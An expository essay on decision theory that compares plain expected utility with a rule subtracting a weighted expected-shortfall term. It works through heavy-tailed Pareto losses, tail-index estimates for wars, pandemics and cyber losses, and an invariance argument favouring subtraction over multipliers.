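# Subtracting a tail-risk term from expected utility when catastrophes are heavy-tailed

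## Expected utility, heavy tails and measures of tail risk

A tail-penalised decision rule scores an option by its expected utility minus a weighted measure of how bad its worst outcomes are. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, and the standard rule in decision theory scores options by it alone. Much of the dissatisfaction with the standard rule comes from catastrophes. A very unlikely disaster may barely change the average, and under some probability distributions the possible losses are so extreme that the average is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion and infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

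The debate takes the concept of utility from decision theory and measures of tail risk from the statistics of insurance and finance.

### Options and their expected utility

An option is a probability distribution over outcomes: a list of the things that might happen, with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. Economists usually call it a lottery, as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* does, even when nobody is gambling. If outcome i has probability p_i and utility x_i, the expected utility of the option is

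E[X] = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + … + p_n x_n,

where X stands for the utility of whichever outcome occurs. The rule is to choose the option for which this sum is largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A choice under risk therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as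 well as on their order.

When options are ranked by expected utility, only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every utility, leaves the ranking unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but the ratio of two temperature rises is the same on both scales. The zero point of utility is therefore arbitrary, and a negative utility does not by itself mean a bad outcome. This is harmless when a rule only takes averages, but if a rule combines an average with a measure of risk in the wrong way, adding a constant to every utility can change the ranking.

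### Two senses of "utility"

The word has two meanings, and a good deal of confusion about risk comes from sliding between them.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli used expected utility to explain why a sure sum of money can be better than a gamble with the same average payoff. Each further coin is worth less to someone who already has many, and he averaged the benefit that the money brings. The theory later lost favour, and Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports that few economists still supported it by the early 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944, starting instead from a person's preferences among lotteries. They showed that if those preferences obey certain axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers, called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, summarise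 the person's choices under risk.

The other meaning of "utility" is how good an outcome is, for a person or overall. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that economists confused the two meanings and that moral philosophers have copied the mistake. In his example, the goodness of a day is the number of hours spent thinking about deep problems in philosophy. If utility in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense measured goodness, one such hour for certain would be exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds that unattractive, since the safe hour may well be better. The axioms do not require this conclusion, because utility can be a concave function of goodness, one whose graph flattens as it rises, which makes risk to goodness bad. Broome calls the assumption that risk to goodness is neutral "Bernoulli's Hypothesis".

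As Broome recounts, Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new number. The original scale is convenient, but in Arrow's view it has no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi disagreed for decades. He held that the numbers express how much importance a person attaches to various goals. In a late paper, *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he stressed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had set aside any pleasure or displeasure in the act of gambling itself, and he complained that readers often misinterpreted their utility functions.

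Broome thinks Harsanyi's argument from the meaning of the word is weak, but he finds a better one in Harsanyi's work. Harsanyi proved that the general good is a sum of individual utilities if three premises hold: each person's good obeys the axioms of expected utility, so does the general good, and a prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better overall. The same numbers then serve to weigh one person's chances of gain against her chances of loss and to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Broome allows that this makes it more plausible that the numbers measure wellbeing. It does not prove that they do, and anyone who disagrees can offer a separate account of what a quantity of wellbeing is.

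The case for a tail penalty depends on what X represents. If X summarizes someone's choices under risk, it already reflects any dislike she has of rare disasters, and a further deduction for tail risk counts that dislike twice. If X measures how good outcomes are, its average isn't automatically the right basis for choice, so whether to subtract something for the worst cases is an open question.

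### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. For catastrophes, the important feature of the tail is how fast the chance that the size of a loss, L, exceeds x shrinks as x grows. The tail is heavy if that chance shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) uses a standard test for heavy tails based on the moment generating function, which is the average of e^(tL) for a loss L and a positive number t. The factor e^(tL) grows exponentially with the loss, but the average is finite for a small enough t if the probabilities of large losses fall at least exponentially fast. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives a version in which the tail is heavy when the average is infinite for every positive t. Under this definition,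 the normal and gamma distributions are thin-tailed, as is every distribution with a largest possible loss, however large. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed.

Some textbooks draw the line elsewhere. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) looks at the moments, the averages of L, L², L³ and so on, and counts a tail as light if all of them are finite. By that test the lognormal is light, because its moments are all finite although its moment generating function is not. The two tests agree about the distribution that matters most here, the Pareto law, for which the chance of a loss above x is

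P(L > x) = (θ / x)^a, for x at or above θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and the exponent a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Distributions whose tails follow such a power of x, up to a slowly varying factor, are called power laws.

A Pareto tail shrinks much more slowly than an exponential one. If the chance of a loss above a certain size is one in a thousand, the chance of a loss more than twice that size is one in a million under an exponential distribution starting at zero, but one in two thousand under a Pareto distribution with index 1.

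The k-th moment of a Pareto loss is finite only when k is below the tail index a, so the mean, or first moment, is finite only when a is above 1. It then equals θ × a / (a − 1), which is 2θ for an index of 2 and 11θ for an index of 1.1. At an index of 1 the mean is infinite, because each time the loss doubles, the chance of exceeding it halves. Losses between θ and 2θ therefore add as much to the mean as those between 2θ and 4θ, or between 4θ and 8θ, and there are infinitely many such bands.

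Indices this low have been estimated from data. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) collect published estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear power accidents and cyber losses, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. They acknowledge that financial losses cannot be unlimited because the world contains a finite amount of money, but argue that models with an infinite average often fit the records better and that cutting off the tail at a chosen point can give varying or misleading results.

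Ruin is a loss after which no further gains are possible, such as bankruptcy for a gambler or extinction for a species. It is a property of a single outcome, whereas a heavy tail is a property of a whole distribution, and either can occur without the other. A gambler who stakes everything on one coin toss risks ruin even though the distribution has no heavy tail, and an insurer with large reserves may survive many losses drawn from a very heavy-tailed distribution.

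### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The two common measures of tail risk both start from a small fraction of worst cases, say 1%. Value at risk is the loss exceeded only with that probability. As Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*, this is the smallest loss among the worst 1% of cases, whereas expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss among them. Value at risk is therefore the same whether the losses beyond it are mild or enormous.

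To estimate ES at the 1% level from 1,000 equally likely scenarios, one averages the ten worst outcomes and reverses the sign so that a loss is positive. When many scenarios tie at the threshold, averaging every outcome at or below it can include far more than 1% of the probability. Acerbi and Tasche's general formula corrects this by counting only as much of the tied outcome as is needed to make up exactly 1%. A second paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002), shows that conditional value at risk (CVaR), a name common in optimisation, is the same quantity as ES.

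ES obeys the translation rule, which means that adding a sure amount c to every outcome lowers ES by exactly c. The definition assumes that the average loss is finite, because ES can be infinite for the heaviest tails.

With X as the utility of the outcome, the tail-penalised objective is

J = E[X] − λ × ES(X).

ES(X) is the negative of the average utility over the chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The risk weight λ, which is zero or positive, is how much expected utility one would give up to reduce tail risk by one unit. When λ = 0, the rule is expected utility. Expected utility and ES(X) are both measured in units of utility, so λ has no units.

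### Two options

In a simple example, option A gives a utility of 10 for certain, while option B gives 12 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001.

The expected utility of A is 10. For B it is

0.999 × 12 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 11.988 − 1 = 10.988,

so the plain average favours B by a little under one unit.

A yields 10 in every case, so its worst 1% of cases also average 10. Reversing the sign gives a 1% expected shortfall of −10. A negative shortfall means that even the bad cases are gains on the chosen scale.

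For B the disaster fills only 0.1% of the probability, a tenth of the worst 1%. The remaining 0.9% has to come from the ordinary outcome of 12. The average over the worst 1% is therefore

(0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.009 × 12) / 0.01 = (−1 + 0.108) / 0.01 = −89.2,

and the shortfall is 89.2.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 10.988 |
| 1% value at risk | −10 | −12 |
| 1% expected shortfall | −10 | 89.2 |

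Value at risk makes B look like the safer of the two. The disaster has a probability below 1%, so it lies beyond the threshold, and B would have the same value at risk if the outcome of −1,000 were −1,000,000. Averaging all outcomes at or below the threshold also fails. The threshold outcome is 12 and B has no outcome above 12, so the average is the overall mean of 10.988.

Option B represents a rare large loss and keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. It is not strictly heavy-tailed, because its losses stop at 1,000. A heavy-tailed version would replace the single bad outcome with losses that follow a power law.

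The example also shows that the case for a tail-risk penalty depends on which sense of utility is used. If the numbers summarise choices, the −1,000 reflects which risks the chooser accepts. She is indifferent between a sure 10 and a gamble on 12 or −1,000 when the chance p of the bad outcome satisfies 12(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10, which gives p = 2/1,012, just under 0.2%. The chance in option B is about half that, so by her own preferences she takes B, and a penalty large enough to reverse the choice would contradict the preferences that produced the number. If the numbers measure goodness, the −1,000 means only that the disaster is 505 times as far below 10 as 12 is above it. That leaves open whether two extra units the rest of the time are worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster.

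## How rare extreme harms mislead an average

Expected utility accounts for a catastrophe by subtracting its probability multiplied by its harm. In option B, the disaster leaves the chooser 1,012 units below the ordinary outcome of 12. At a probability of 0.001, this lowers B's expected utility by 1.012 units, from 12 to 10.988. If the harm were twice as large, the reduction would be 2.024 units, and B's expected utility would be 9.976, below the sure 10 of option A.

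The tail-risk term is only as accurate as the numbers behind it. Past outcomes may include no disaster, the estimated probability of one may be wrong, and the calculation that produced that estimate may contain an unnoticed mistake. Heavy tails create a further difficulty even when every number is right, because most of the average can come from cases so rare that hardly anyone will ever observe one.

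### Samples without a disaster

Suppose an analyst does not know the probabilities and estimates the value of B from 500 independent trials. The chance that none of them ends in disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The sample mean is then 12, and the analyst sees no sign that B is dangerous. The chance of exactly one disaster is about 30%. The mean is then (499 × 12 − 1,000) / 500 = 9.976, and B looks worse than A. These two most likely results miss the true value by the same 1.012 units in opposite directions, and no sample of 500 can come closer.

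The method is unbiased because its errors cancel over many such samples. But the analyst has only one sample, and it will more likely than not make B look better than it is. She would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

When losses are heavy-tailed, a sample mean can mislead even if the sample includes extreme events. Corral (2024) explains in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that the sample mean never settles when the tail index is below 1, and tends to grow as data accumulate. When the index is between 1 and 2, the true mean is finite, but estimates of it fluctuate wildly.

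The worst case so far is a poor guide too. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, contrast two measures of hurricanes. In 2015 Hurricane Patricia broke the record for low central pressure, a measure of intensity, by 1.1%, a small margin typical of a thin tail. Damage has a heavier tail. A normal distribution fitted to United States hurricane damages implies that only 1% of storms should exceed $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 did.

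### Errors in the probability

B stays ahead of A only while the probability of disaster, p, is below the break-even point found earlier, which is just under 0.002, or about twice the assumed 0.001.

Data rarely settle a difference that small. A run of 500 trials without a disaster has a probability of 61% if p is 0.001 and 37% if p is 0.002. Such a run is only about 1.65 times as likely under the lower value, so it is weak evidence for a choice that depends on which value is right.

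The analyst could also overestimate B by much more than they could underestimate it. If the disaster turns out to be impossible, B is worth 12, about one unit more than the analyst thought. If its chance is really 1%, B is worth 1.88, about nine units less.

### Errors in the calculation

For many of the worst catastrophes there are no trials at all, and the probability comes from a scientific argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the argument is sound. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the soundness of the argument. Then

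P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S).

A safety report estimates only P(C | S), the probability of catastrophe if the report is sound. In one example, that estimate is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. That is nearly all the risk, and it makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure.

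The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. These are loose proxies for the error rate in physics, and many of the errors are minor. Still, we can accept a one-in-a-billion estimate as it stands only if the chance of a serious flaw is tiny, or if a flaw would leave catastrophe almost as unlikely as before.

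Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a large danger.

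For its successor, the Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. At that level the first term of the formula hardly matters. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and called for more analysis before relying on the safety report.

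They also concede that nobody has much idea what P(C | not S) is, and their argument is most open to challenge on this point. A physicist can believe that a safety report contains mistakes and still think it wildly improbable that a collider could destroy the planet. If she puts that chance at one in a billion, the alarming result disappears. The formula shows that the second term matters, but the size of that term has to be estimated separately.

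When a risk estimate is very close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so an unnoticed error is more likely to have made the risk look too low than too high. For middling probabilities, the error could just as well go either way. Allowing for such errors does not forbid every action. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil is no likelier to end the world than holding on to it, so the expected losses cancel. Analysis is still useful despite the possibility of error, because a second, independent argument for safety covers some of the cases in which the first might fail.

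The correction is largest for tiny probabilities, but it can also change the ranking at option B's probability of 0.001. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis behind that figure is wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199, which is just enough to put A ahead.

### Averages that come from the tail

Now suppose the probabilities are exactly right and losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum of 1, so that P(L > x) = x^(−a). Four steps give the share of the mean that comes from the worst fraction q of losses.

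1. The value at risk v is the loss exceeded with probability q. Solving v^(−a) = q gives v = q^(−1/a).
2. Among losses above v, the chance of exceeding a larger amount x is x^(−a) / v^(−a) = (v/x)^a. This is again a Pareto law with index a, but its minimum is v.
3. For a above 1, the mean of a Pareto law is its minimum times a / (a − 1). The mean of all losses is therefore a / (a − 1), and the expected shortfall, which is the mean of those above v, is v × a / (a − 1).
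4. The worst fraction contributes q × ES to the mean. Dividing by the mean leaves q × v, which equals q^(1 − 1/a).

Taleb and Douady (2014) derive the same formula in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. It gives the following values for the worst 1%.

| Tail index a | Mean loss | 1% value at risk | 1% expected shortfall | Share of the mean from the worst 1% |
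|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 65.8 | 724 | 66% |

With an index of 3, the mean is a fair summary of what usually happens. With an index of 1.1, the mean is 11, but half of all losses are below 1.9 and about 93% are below the mean. The worst millionth of losses accounts for 28% of the mean, compared with 0.01% when the index is 3.

This concentration makes the sampling problem much worse. Taleb and Douady simulated losses with a tail index of 1.1, for which the worst 1% have a true share of 65.8% of the total. The estimated share averaged only 41% in samples of 1,000 and was still 61% in samples of 100 million, because most samples lack the few enormous losses that account for much of the mean.

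As the index falls towards 1, the exponent 1 − 1/a falls to zero, so any fixed fraction of worst cases, however small, accounts for a share of the mean that approaches 100%. At an index of 1.01, the mean is 101 and the worst 1% of cases account for over 95% of it. Near 1, small errors in the index also cause large errors in the mean, which is 6 for an index of 1.2 and 21 for 1.05.

When the tail index is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite at every level, like the mean, while value at risk stays finite (100, for an index of exactly 1). Luck also no longer evens out over many independent risks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, prove that for such losses, splitting an exposure evenly among several independent risks, instead of holding it all in one, raises the chance of exceeding any given level above the minimum.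 They also show that this cannot happen when the mean is finite.

### Tail indices of real harms

This matters in practice only if the tail indices of real harms are low enough. Some researchers report 1/a, and others report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1. The estimates below are all in terms of a.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated a tail index between 0.63 and 0.67, and it stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples they made by deleting up to a tenth of the tail observations. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used better records from a shorter period, 1823 to 2003, and found an index of about 0.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

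Clauset's work also shows how slowly evidence accumulates under such a tail. Large wars have been rarer since 1945, and many scholars think this change will last. In his simulations, which hold the risk of war constant, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance by the usual statistical standard. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. Clauset claims to have ruled out a dramatic decline in the risk of war, but not a smaller one.

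Taken literally, an index below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war or disease can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world population corresponds to infinity, fit a power law on the stretched scale, and convert back to get a finite "shadow mean". For wars, the shadow mean was about two to three times the sample mean, depending on the cut-off.

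Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same method to pandemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. From 72 epidemics since 429 BC with more than 1,000 deaths each, they estimated a tail index *a* of about 0.62. Their correction raised the average toll from 4.9 million in the raw data to 7 million. But the fit is based on the roughly 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. They report 1/*a* as 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, and a conventional 95% interval includes values of *a* above 1, for which the mean is finite without any correction.

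Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the power law. He fitted a lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite, to the same 72 epidemics. Artificial data drawn from it reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of an infinite mean. The estimated index also rose as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal. In his test, the power law fit adequately only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. These epidemics matter most for the average, and their death tolls are compatible with either distribution.

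Estimates for other disasters and for financial losses also cluster around 1. Besides the earthquake and nuclear figures, Chen and Wang list about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight banking estimates are below 1, but only two of them significantly. Hurricane damages in the United States have a thinner tail, though Conte and Kelly still report an infinite variance, which means an index of 2 or less.

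Cyber losses are harder to classify. Chen and Wang report a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean, while *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds about 1.24, which implies a finite one, in a set of cybercrime complaints, mostly about fraud. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) describes another database, in which 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the threshold would divide the share by the same number. Here the share falls by a factor of 3.6 and then 8.2, equivalent to tail indices of 0.55 and 0.92. A tail that thins faster at larger losses looks more lognormal than Pareto, though three figures are weak evidence. For the sizes of data breaches caused by hacking, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds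 that a lognormal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fit equally well.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that one can never be sure a real dataset came from a distribution with an infinite mean. The evidence does support the weaker claim that, for several of the worst kinds of harm, the tail index is low enough that a few events dominate any estimate of the mean, whichever distribution is correct.

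### Better probabilities instead of a penalty

A defender of plain expected utility can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it calls for a tail-risk penalty. Unlucky samples, wrong probabilities and flawed calculations are faults in the estimate. The rule is to average over the probabilities that the evidence supports, and an analyst who assigns zero probability to disaster after 500 quiet trials has not done so. The correction that Ord and colleagues propose is ordinary probability theory, and an analyst who makes it can go on maximising expected utility.

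The defender can add that a penalty computed from bad estimates is no safer, because expected shortfall depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate from a sample. In the 61% of samples without a disaster, every outcome of B is 12, so its estimated expected shortfall is −12, compared with −10 for A. Subtracting the tail term then increases B's lead. With one disaster among the 500 trials, the worst 1% consists of five outcomes and the estimated shortfall is 190.4, more than twice the true value of 89.2.

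A penalty also doesn't work well as an allowance for error. When the chance of disaster p is below 1%, the 1% expected shortfall of B is 101,200p − 12. The tail-penalised objective therefore ranks B against a sure outcome exactly as expected utility would if the disaster were (1 + 100λ) / (1 + λ) times as likely, where λ is the risk weight. A risk weight of 0.01 almost doubles the probability. No risk weight can multiply it by more than 100, but in Ord and colleagues' example the report's figure needed multiplying by a thousand. The allowance is also the same for a well-tested estimate as for a guess.

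This reply is convincing when better probabilities are available, but for many catastrophes they aren't. Corral calculated the average toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, using the same tail index of 0.62 each time but thinning the far tail in different ways. Some versions capped deaths at a world population of eight billion, while others had no hard cap and let the probabilities fall exponentially at very high tolls. The averages ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million deaths. The method of Cirillo and Taleb gave 26.5 million, more than the 18.3 million from a power law cut off at the world population, because it concentrates probability close to the death of everyone. Corral calls this concentration unphysical, but he describes his own alternatives as ad hoc. His main conclusion is that the historical record does not contain enough extreme epidemics to show which tail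 is right.

An analyst can still average over the rival tails, but she needs weights that the record does not determine. If she weights Corral's lowest and highest figures equally, the expected toll is about 16 million, nearly all of it from the highest figure. Her answer then depends mostly on the weight she gives the worst model. More observations may help less than she hopes, since Weitzman showed that learning from limited data can leave the tail heavy.

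*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how public bodies assess catastrophic risks, says that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement. It argues that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also an option. That is a reason to use these probabilities, but they are still imprecise. Subtracting a tail-risk penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires choosing a risk weight as well as estimating the tail.

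Rare cases can account for most of an average even when nothing has been estimated wrongly. With a tail index of 1.1 and every probability known exactly, two-thirds of the mean still comes from the worst 1% of cases. Someone who thinks those cases deserve more weight than their probability gives them disagrees with expected utility itself, and better data would not settle that disagreement.

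## Subtracting a risk term compared with multiplying expected utility

There is more than one way to include a measure of risk in an option's score so that the worst cases count for more than their probabilities. A natural one is to multiply the option's expected utility by a number that is smaller for riskier options. The tail-penalised objective J instead subtracts a risk term from expected utility. The choice matters because a multiplier can reverse a ranking even when nothing about the options has changed.

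A multiplier has no effect if it is the same positive number for every option. Multiplying 10 and 10.988 by 0.9 gives 9 and 9.889, and option B is still ahead of option A. To affect choices, the multiplier has to vary with risk. Let M be a multiplier that equals 1 for a sure outcome and falls towards 0 as risk grows. The score is then

M × E[X] = E[X] − (1 − M) × E[X].

A multiplier therefore also makes a deduction, but one proportional to expected utility. For the same M, an option with high expected utility loses more than an option with low expected utility. Two of the three faults below follow directly from this.

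### Three faults of a multiplier

Multiplying expected utility by a risk factor below 1 rewards risk when expected utility is negative. Suppose one option gives −10 for certain and another gives 0 or −20 with equal odds. Both have a mean of −10, but if the risky option's multiplier is one half, it scores −5 and ranks above the sure option. This is a serious fault in a rule for catastrophes, where every available option may be bad. Using a multiplier above 1 for negative means would correct the sign, but the product would still be zero whenever the mean is zero, so an even chance of gaining or losing a million units would score the same as a sure zero.

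Keeping every expected utility positive doesn't solve the problem, because the zero of utility is arbitrary. If A has a multiplier of 1 and B has a multiplier of 0.9, A wins by 10 to 9.89. Subtracting 9 from every utility only relabels the outcomes, but A's expected utility becomes 1 and B's becomes 1.988, so B wins by 1.79 to 1. The deduction for B's risk shrinks from 1.10 to 0.20, although the disaster is still 1,012 units below the ordinary outcome. Adding 1,000 to every original utility would instead raise the deduction to about 101. Subtracting more than 1.108 units reverses the ranking of A and B, so an analyst can determine which option wins by choosing the zero.

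The remaining fault of one popular multiplier, one minus the probability of catastrophe, is that it ignores how bad the catastrophe is. For B it is 0.999. An option C that gives 21.009 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001 has the same expected utility as B, 10.988, and the same multiplier, so both options score 10.977. Yet the 1% expected shortfall is 981 for C and 89.2 for B. The size of the harm affects the score only through expected utility. Multiplying by a survival probability does make sense where zero has a fixed meaning, for instance when nothing of value is left after ruin.

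### Subtraction under a new zero or unit

Changing the scale of utility replaces every X with aX + c, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for all options. Expected utility becomes aE[X] + c. Expected shortfall scales with its argument, since doubling every outcome doubles the average of the worst 1%, and by the translation rule the added c lowers it by c. Therefore

J(aX + c) = aE[X] + c − λ(a × ES(X) − c) = a × J(X) + (1 + λ)c.

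Rescaling utility multiplies every score by the same a and shifts it by the same (1 + λ)c, so the ranking cannot change. With a risk weight of λ = 0.1, J is 11 for A and 2.068 for B. Subtracting 9 from every utility lowers both scores by 9.9, to 1.1 and −7.832, so A still leads by 8.932.

Subtracting the risk term also works when expected utility is negative. The sure −10 and the even chance of 0 or −20 both have an expected utility of −10, but their expected shortfalls are 10 and 20, so J is lower for the risky option at every positive risk weight.

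Some subtracted terms lack this property. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, grows with the square of the scale. If an analyst switches to a unit of utility one-tenth the size, every mean becomes ten times larger and every variance a hundred times larger. The ranking of options by mean minus a multiple of variance can then change unless the analyst also divides that multiple by ten.

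### Deriving the subtracted form

J is invariant to changes of zero and unit, but other rules might be too. Under certain conditions, the only other invariant rules are those that subtract a risk term in the same way.

Describe each option by its mean m and a spread d. The spread is zero for a sure outcome and positive otherwise, does not change when a constant is added to every outcome, and doubles when every outcome doubles. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is one such measure. Another is the gap between the mean and the average of the worst 1% of cases, which equals m + ES(X). It is 0 for A and 100.188 for B. Now suppose that a ranking of options meets five conditions:

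1. It depends only on m and d.
2. Of two options with the same spread, it puts the one with the higher mean first.
3. It is continuous, so if one option is at least as good as another all along a converging sequence of cases, it is at least as good in the limit.
4. Adding the same constant to every outcome of both options leaves their order unchanged.
5. Multiplying every outcome of both options by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

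The first step of the proof is to show that some sure amount is exactly as good as an option with mean 0 and spread 1. If every sure amount, however low, were better than the option, then by rescaling, every sure amount would also be better than an option with mean 0 and any smaller spread. As the spread shrinks to zero, continuity would make a sure −1 at least as good as a sure 0, which contradicts the preference for higher means. The same argument in reverse shows that the option can't be better than every sure amount. So some sure amounts are at least as good as the option and some are at most as good, and by continuity at least one is both. This amount is written −k.

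The rest takes two steps. Multiply everything by d: an option with mean 0 and spread d is exactly as good as a sure −kd. Then add m: an option with mean m and spread d is exactly as good as a sure m − kd. Since larger sure amounts are better, the ranking has the score

m − k × d.

On a graph with the spread d on the horizontal axis and the mean m on the vertical axis, all options as good as a sure amount s lie on the line m = s + kd. Every line has slope k, so the indifference curves are parallel. A multiplier M(d) that depends only on the spread gives the curves m = s / M(d), which rise more steeply the larger s is, so their steepness depends on the arbitrary choice of zero.

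To show that k is positive, the proof needs the further assumption that spread is bad. When d is m + ES(X), the score becomes (1 − k)m − k × ES(X). Dividing by 1 − k gives J, with λ = k / (1 − k), so every finite λ ≥ 0 corresponds to a k with 0 ≤ k < 1. At k = 1 the mean drops out and the score depends only on the tail.

Each condition excludes some rules that would otherwise be possible.

| Condition dropped | A rule that becomes possible |
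|---|---|
| Only the mean and one spread matter | Subtract two different spreads, or whichever of the two is larger |
| A higher mean is better | Rank by spread alone |
| Continuity | Rank by the mean and use the spread only to break ties |
| Invariance to shifts | For positive means, use a multiplier such as e^(−d/m) |
| Invariance to rescaling | Subtract a curved function of the spread, such as its square |

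Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, prove a closely related result that starts from scores instead of rankings. They work with losses, so their signs are reversed here. If a score depends only on the mean m and a spread d, rises by c when every outcome rises by c, and never falls when outcomes improve, it must equal m − g(d) for some increasing function g. The key step is to subtract the mean from every outcome, which leaves a score that depends only on the spread. If the score must also scale with the stakes, g must be a straight line through zero.

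Without the scaling condition, g can be zero for small risks. Han and colleagues suggest a version that penalizes only the amount by which the spread exceeds a threshold θ. A decision maker who worries about disasters but is indifferent to everyday variation may well want such a rule. But θ is measured in units of utility, so she must convert it whenever she changes the unit.

A defender of multipliers could make the same reply about the zero, by choosing one and converting the rule whenever the labels change. That is consistent, but the defender must then explain why this particular zero should determine how much weight risk gets, and an arbitrary scale provides no reason.

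The shift condition can also be read more strictly, with the added constant as a real improvement in every outcome. On this reading, being better off in every case never changes how much one would give up to avoid a risk. This is doubtful for money, since a loss that would ruin a poor person may hardly matter to a rich one. It is more plausible for utility, because a concave utility function already reflects the diminishing value of extra money. *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index* (Safra and Segal, 1997) uses the term "constant risk aversion" for rankings that stay the same under both shifts and rescalings.

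Safra and Segal also show how important the first condition is. By combining constant risk aversion with other axioms, they obtain several specific forms, including a version of disappointment aversion, which gives more weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations. Invariance alone therefore does not determine which measure of spread to use, or even that there should be only one.

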